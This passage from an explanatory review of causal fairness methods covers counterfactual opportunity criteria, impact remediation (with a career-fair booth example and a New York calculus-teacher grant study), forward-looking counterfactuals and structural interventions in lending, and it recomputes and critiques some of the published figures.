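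A minority applicant has one route to the job, which is to be qualified. A majority applicant gets an offer with any score. The basic version of the method gives these results:

| Applicant | Share of counterfactual offers in which the applicant is qualified |
|---|---|
| Minority | 100% |
| Majority | 50% |
| Everyone | 67% |

The last figure is 67 percent because two-thirds of offers go to the majority. Neither group matches it, so the rule fails the criterion for both.

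A rejected minority applicant with a score of −1 has qualified counterfactual scores that average 0.80, so her required effort is 1.80 if effort is measured as the average distance. In their own illustration of this rule, Bynum and colleagues instead draw new scores from around the person's current one, which lowers her required effort to about 1.53. Average distance can also overstate the effort needed. An applicant at −0.1 needs to gain barely more than 0.1 to get the job, but the basic version puts her effort at 0.90. Measuring effort by the smallest sufficient change would avoid this.

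The criterion is also undefined when an outcome is impossible. This rule never rejects majority applicants, so the left side of the equation is undefined for them when *y\** is a rejection. If the employer hired only majority applicants, a minority applicant's routes to an offer would also be undefined, so this most extreme form of discrimination needs a separate check.

### The sampling algorithm and the experiments

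For larger models, the algorithm estimates these distributions by brute force:

1. Infer each person's noise terms from the data.
2. Draw a counterfactual set of noise terms for each person, keeping the immutable ones.
3. Run the unchanged equations to get each person's counterfactual features and outcome.
4. Repeat many times, then use the draws that match the outcome of interest.

Bynum and colleagues tested the criteria on two simulated hiring datasets of 500 applicants each, with age group as the protected attribute. They treated age-related circumstances as immutable and other background factors as mutable. In the first scenario, two qualifications are balanced across age groups. In the second, age-related circumstances also affect the first qualification, perhaps through unequal access to training, and the average for that qualification differs by 1 point between the groups.

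They also used a sample of 5,000 from the law school data, with race reduced to majority and minority. Of the four predictors, one was random, one used every feature, one used only college grades and admission-test scores, and one was built with the 2017 counterfactual fairness method. In both tests, they compared each person with a whole group instead of the entire population.

| Data | Opportunity set | Which predictors pass |
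|---|---|---|
| Hiring, balanced | Both qualifications and other mutable factors | Those using only mutable factors |
| Hiring, unbalanced | The same | None |
| Hiring, unbalanced | The same without the first qualification | Those ignoring that qualification and age-related circumstances |
| Law school | Noise terms for grades and test score | The random and counterfactually fair predictors |
| Law school | The same plus the test score itself | None |

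Changing an individual's outcome took more effort in the unbalanced scenario, but changing a group's outcomes often took more in the balanced one. In both scenarios, changing outcomes was typically harder for the age group with the worse average circumstances.

### Why a random predictor fails

Under this definition, a coin toss can be unfair even though it gives everyone the same chance. The toss has no connection to anyone's qualifications, so knowing its result doesn't change their distribution. The predictor therefore drops out of the equation, which then compares only the qualifications this person could have had with those of other people. If these differ because of unequal access to training, changing the coin won't make them equal. Bynum and colleagues conclude that achieving fairness would require changing the process that produced the imbalance.

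This follows from the definition, so the simulation illustrates the conclusion but isn't independent evidence for it. The conclusion also depends on counting the unequal qualification as opportunity. An employer who considers the difference legitimate can remove it from the opportunity set, and some predictors will then pass. This choice is similar to deciding whether a mediator is resolving in the ranking method, and the authors acknowledge that it is a moral one.

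The individual criterion is also stricter than the conclusion requires. Suppose age-related circumstances had the same distribution in both age groups, with an average of 0. Under the equations for the unbalanced scenario, an applicant whose circumstances were 1 point above average would have a first qualification averaging 2 across the counterfactual draws, compared with 0 for the other group. A random predictor would still fail the individual criterion for this applicant, although neither age group was worse off. The group-level criterion would measure only the gap between groups, but the paper's experiments on opportunity use only the individual one.

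The analyst must also decide which factors people can change. The basic version of the method lets people change these mutable factors by any amount, which is unrealistic for a parent who can't attend evening classes, for example. If the analyst marks training as mutable when one group has little access to it, the method will understate that group's disadvantage. The analyst can set tighter limits, but doing so requires evidence about what different people can do.

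Backtracking avoids modularity in the technical sense because it never replaces an equation, but it doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. The law school model still calculates test scores from race and sex. And if schooling is part of what defines race, varying someone's schooling while holding race fixed separates two things they consider inseparable.

The authors acknowledge that the sampling algorithm does not scale. If an applicant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an offer, 1,000 draws produce one usable case on average. Intersectional analysis would make this problem worse, because small groups provide few people to sample from. The definitions allow groups that combine several attributes, but the experiments compare only two age groups and two racial groups, so they don't test the method on an intersectional group.

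## Choosing interventions that reduce an existing inequality

If even a coin toss can count as unfair when people had unequal access to training, a better decision rule won't be enough. In the 2018 preprint *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Russell and colleagues, including Loftus, called constraints on predictions "often too little, too late", because disadvantaged people have already suffered discrimination by the time anyone collects the training data. Impact remediation, which Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich proposed in a 2021 paper, is a method for finding the real-world interventions that would most reduce a measured gap between groups within a budget.

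### How impact remediation works

The user divides the population both by social group, which can be intersectional, and by site, such as a school, where a single intervention reaches everyone. The user then measures the outcome for each group at each site and lists possible interventions. Making that list requires some knowledge of how the gap arose.

Next comes a causal model that predicts each group's outcome at each site under any plan. A plan *z* is a list of ones and zeros showing which sites get the intervention. The model allows for interference, meaning that an intervention at one site can affect outcomes at another. Group *k*'s predicted rate across the whole population is

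$$\mu_k(z) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i} n_k^{(i)}\, E\big[Y_k^{(i)}(z)\big]$$

where *i* runs over the sites, *Y* is the outcome, *n<sub>k</sub>* is the size of the group and *n<sub>k</sub><sup>(i)</sup>* is the number of its members at site *i*. The disparity adds up the gaps between every pair of groups:

$$\delta(z) = \sum_{k<k'} \big|\mu_k(z) - \mu_{k'}(z)\big|$$

The last step is to find the plan with the smallest disparity that uses at most *b* interventions.

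Bynum and colleagues leave the measure of disparity open. Someone who only wants every group to reach a minimum rate κ, and doesn't mind gaps above it, can minimize the total shortfall instead:

$$\sum_k \max\big(\kappa - \mu_k(z),\, 0\big)$$

Either version can include a "do no harm" constraint, which requires μ<sub>k</sub>(*z*) to be at least as high as group *k*'s rate with no intervention. Without this constraint, a plan can narrow a gap by making the better-off group worse off. The user can also fix a target and search for the cheapest plan that meets it.

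### One booth, two universities

In the paper's small example, an employer wants to even out job applications from two gender groups, A and B, and can afford one career-fair booth. University 1 has 100 students in group A and 150 in group B, of whom 10 percent and 20 percent currently apply. University 2 has 75 students in group A and 100 in group B, of whom 5 percent and 10 percent apply.

Students can attend either fair, so a booth at one university raises applications at both. If the booth is at university 2, the model predicts that 15 percent of group A will apply at each university. For group B, it predicts 25 percent at university 1 and 15 percent at university 2. Group B's overall rate is then (150 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.15) / 250 = 0.21. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

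| Booth | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Gap | Expected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.081 | 53.75 |
| University 1 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.083 | 87.5 |
| University 2 | 0.150 | 0.210 | 0.060 | 78.75 |

An employer who wanted as many applicants as possible would choose university 1, and the gap would grow slightly. Impact remediation chooses university 2.

It's less obvious that university 2 is the better choice for group A, whose application rate is higher with the booth at university 1. University 2 is preferred because the booth there does less for group B. The "do no harm" constraint doesn't rule it out, since both groups are better off with either booth than with none. The minimum-rate measure would reverse the decision, even with the same causal model. With a minimum of 16 percent, group A falls short by 0.3 percentage points if the booth is at university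 1 and by 1 point if it is at university 2.

### Calculus teachers in New York

The larger case study reworks an example from *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impacts* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which Loftus also co-wrote. Its method maximizes the total benefit of a set of interventions while limiting how much anyone gains because of race or another protected attribute.

Kusner and colleagues explain the limit with two people who have the same qualifications and live in the same neighborhood. The government can pay for one of them to move somewhere with better transport. Person 1 belongs to the majority race. If person 1 gets the subsidy, their annual incomes in five years will be $100,000 and $10,000, because the move sets off a decline in the old neighborhood. If person 2 gets it, person 1 will earn $60,000 and person 2 will earn $50,000. The total is $110,000 either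 way, so maximizing it can't settle the matter. The method therefore requires

$$E[Y(a, z)] - E[Y(a', z)] < \tau$$

for every person and every alternative race *a′*, where *a* is the person's actual race. The left side is the person's "counterfactual privilege". The two people differ only in race, so each can stand in for the other's counterfactual. Person 1's privilege is $90,000 under the first plan and $10,000 under the second, and a limit of $20,000 would allow only the second. (The paper sets the limit at zero and checks only the person who gets the subsidy. Applied to both people, a zero limit would rule out both plans.)

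For schools, applying this limit requires predicting a school's outcomes as if its racial makeup were different, the kind of counterfactual that critics dispute. Impact remediation drops the limit and measures outcomes by group instead.

Bynum and colleagues collected data on 490 New York public schools for 2017–18. They imagined grants that would let 100 of the schools hire calculus teachers, and used the share of students taking college entrance exams as a rough measure of access to higher education. There are more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways to pick 100 schools out of 490, so they used an integer-programming solver to search for the best choice.

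In their model, students can take calculus at their own school or at any of the five nearest. The calculus part of group *k*'s equation at school *i* is

$$\alpha_k^{T} r^{(i)} \cdot \max_{j \in N(i)} \; s(i,j)\,\max\big(C^{(j)}, z^{(j)}\big)$$

Here *N(i)* is the school and its five neighbors, and *s(i,j)* is larger for nearer schools. *C* is 1 if a school already teaches calculus, and *z* is 1 if it gets a grant, so a grant to a school that already has calculus changes nothing. The weights α<sub>k</sub> are estimated from the data. Because *r* is the school's racial makeup, race is still a predictor, even though the model no longer treats it as a cause. Other terms cover advanced courses and the number of counselors.

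The disparity figures below are sums over the 21 pairs of racial groups. Dividing by 21 gives the average gap between two groups.

| Plan | Disparity | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No grants | 1.429 | 6.80 |
| Impact remediation | 1.386 | 6.60 |
| Impact remediation with "do no harm" | 1.394 | 6.64 |
| 2019 method | 1.435 | 6.83 |

The 2019 method raises total exam-taking the most, as it is designed to do, but much of the gain goes to groups that already have high rates. Its limit on privilege made little difference. The strictest limit any plan could meet was 0.567, which still allows a school's exam-taking rate to be almost 57 percentage points higher because of its racial makeup.

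Impact remediation reduces the disparity, but only by 3 percent. A hundred new calculus teachers would narrow the average gap by a fifth of a percentage point. The small reduction may be due more to the intervention than to the method, since no way of choosing schools can produce a large reduction if adding calculus teachers has little effect.

### Who counts in the disparity measure

Without the "do no harm" constraint, the rate for students of two or more races falls by 1.35 percent. The disparity formula helps explain why the solver's solution includes this decrease. Each group's weight depends on its rank, as the observed exam-taking rates show.

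| Group | Observed rate | Change in disparity per point gained (small gains) |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 24.3% | −6 |
| Black | 24.9% | −4 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 25.8% | −2 |
| Two or more races | 29.7% | 0 |
| White | 32.9% | +2 |
| Pacific Islander | 35.5% | +4 |
| Asian | 40.0% | +6 |

Students of two or more races have the middle rate. If it drops, they fall further behind three groups and move closer to three others, and the changes cancel out. The solver can therefore lower their rate without increasing the measured inequality, so the constraint is needed. It's also hard to see why a new calculus class would discourage these students from taking entrance exams. An error in the regression seems at least as likely as a real harm, and Bynum and colleagues say that understanding the result would take a full analysis of the model's fit and coefficients.

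The formula also does not account for the size of each group. This keeps a large group from outweighing a small one, which is useful for intersectional analysis, but it gives the noisiest estimates as much influence as the most reliable ones.

Bynum and colleagues' method would also let a user split each of the seven racial groups by gender. The resulting fourteen groups would form 91 pairs, 49 of them between a male and a female group. Differences between male and female students would then matter a lot, and the solver might choose different schools. Neither grouping is correct in general, so someone has to decide before the solver runs which gaps matter.

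The paper presents the grants as hypothetical and leaves a rigorous test of the model's sensitivity for later work. I worry most about the estimated effect of calculus. Schools that teach it may also have more money or more students who already plan on college, and a regression on one year of data would include some of the effect of those differences in its estimate for calculus. The predicted gains are small enough that a modest error could change which schools look best.

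### Planning for the same people

The schools model gives the same prediction to any two schools with the same measured features and the same access to courses, even if one has always sent far more students to the exams. In *Counterfactuals for the Future*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2023) ask when a planner should use such past differences by carrying each unit's own noise term into the prediction. They call this prediction a forward-looking counterfactual, because counterfactuals usually concern the past.

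Suppose a school is deciding which students to tutor. Family income and encouragement from parents affect test scores but aren't in the data. If the school wants to help only the students it has already measured, and their home lives will be much the same next year, this year's noise terms are informative because they reflect those unmeasured factors. If it wants a rule for new students, it can use only their covariates, which are measured features such as grade level.

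Bynum and colleagues illustrate the difference with four units and the equation *Y* = *X* + *Z* + *U*, where *X* is a covariate, *Z* is 1 for a treated unit and *U* is the noise term.

| Unit | *X* | *U* | Outcome if untreated | Outcome if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The budget covers two treatments. A rule based on *X* has to treat units 1 and 2 together or units 3 and 4 together. In the wider population, treating everyone with *X* = 0 is the better rule. For these four units it gives outcomes of 1, 2, 2 and 3, whereas treating units 1 and 3 gives everyone a 2. The paper compares the results using Gini welfare, which rewards both higher and more equal outcomes:

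$$W = \int_0^\infty \big(1 - P(y)\big)^2\, dy$$

*P(y)* is the share of units with an outcome of *y* or less. Welfare is 1 + (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 1.625 under the covariate rule and 2 when units 1 and 3 get the treatment. The average outcome is 2 in both cases, so the difference in welfare comes entirely from how equal the outcomes are.

The point about covariates is fair, but a planner could reach the same answer without counterfactuals by treating the two units with the lowest current outcomes. The noise terms matter more for predicting what will happen next, and how much they help depends on how stable they are.

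### How stable the noise has to be

To study stability, Bynum and colleagues simulated 1,000 units and raised the outcome by 1 for every unit that started below zero. Each unit's noise had a lasting part, with standard deviation σ<sub>μ</sub> across units, and a part that changed every year, with standard deviation σ<sub>U</sub>. They compared the forward-looking prediction with an interventional one, which draws new noise for every unit. They concluded that the forward-looking prediction suits cases where noise is stable enough over time, and also cases where units differ enough from one another, no matter how unstable the noise is.

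The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from their equations. If units have no lasting differences, redrawing the noise reproduces the true distribution of outcomes exactly, so no other prediction can be closer to it than the interventional one. Yet the paper reports that the forward-looking prediction is closer in that case when σ<sub>U</sub> is 5.

The paper's main numerical example has a similar problem. It sets both standard deviations to 5 and compares the variance of outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are. The starting variance should be 1 + 25 + 25 = 51, with the 1 coming from the treatment variable, but the paper gives 12.2. The last column below shows the other values, calculated from the same equations.

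| Variance of outcomes | Published | From the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 12.2 | 51.0 |
| After it, actual | 9.36 | 48.3 |
| After it, forward-looking prediction | 9.61 | 45.6 |
| After it, interventional prediction | 51.1 | 51.1 |

On the published figures, the interventional prediction is more than five times too high. On the recalculated figures, both predictions are off by 2.8, one too high and the other too low. The mismatch might come from using 5 as a variance in one part of the code and as a standard deviation in another.

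Under the equations for this setup, the forward-looking prediction of the variance is more accurate than the interventional one when lasting differences between units are larger than year-to-year changes (σ<sub>μ</sub> > σ<sub>U</sub>), and less accurate when they are smaller. A planner could estimate the size of both kinds of variation from several years of scores, but not from a single year of data like the New York study's.

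### Changing what a decision leads to

Impact remediation plans a single round of interventions. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, follow a gap over many rounds of lending. Each applicant has a probability π of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone above some threshold. A borrower who pays on time gains *k* in future repayment probability, and one who pays late loses *ck*. The expected change for a borrower is

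$$k\big[\pi - c(1-\pi)\big]$$

which is positive only if π is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If a late payment costs twice what an on-time payment earns, a borrower needs better than a two-in-three chance of paying on time to benefit on average. If the two are equal, a chance above one in two is enough.

Zhang and Hosoi show that when the advantaged group has better repayment chances throughout the range, changing a shared approval threshold either preserves the gap or narrows it by hurting the advantaged group without helping the other. They therefore consider lowering the penalty *c*, for example by letting borrowers postpone mortgage payments in a crisis or reducing the effect of one late payment on a credit score. They call this a structural intervention because it changes the consequences of the lender's decision.

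Their simulations compare changing only the threshold, lowering the penalty for everyone, and lowering it twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone. Changing the threshold was more often best for planners who cared mostly about equality, because holding back the better-off group is an easy way to equalize outcomes. Targeting the disadvantaged group was more often best for those who cared mostly about total benefit. The career-fair booth at university 2 is a milder example of holding back the better-off group, since it sacrifices some of group A's gain to reduce group B's by more.

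Zhang and Hosoi also ran the model on Massachusetts mortgage applications from Black and White applicants, estimating repayment risk from a separate set of loans. When late payments cost more than on-time payments earned and a large cut in the penalty was possible, lowering the penalty for everyone worked best. They offer these results as an illustration because the risk estimates use only four features of each loan and count a single late payment as failure. The model also has only two groups, and a policy that narrows the gap between Black and White borrowers could still leave Black women further behind.
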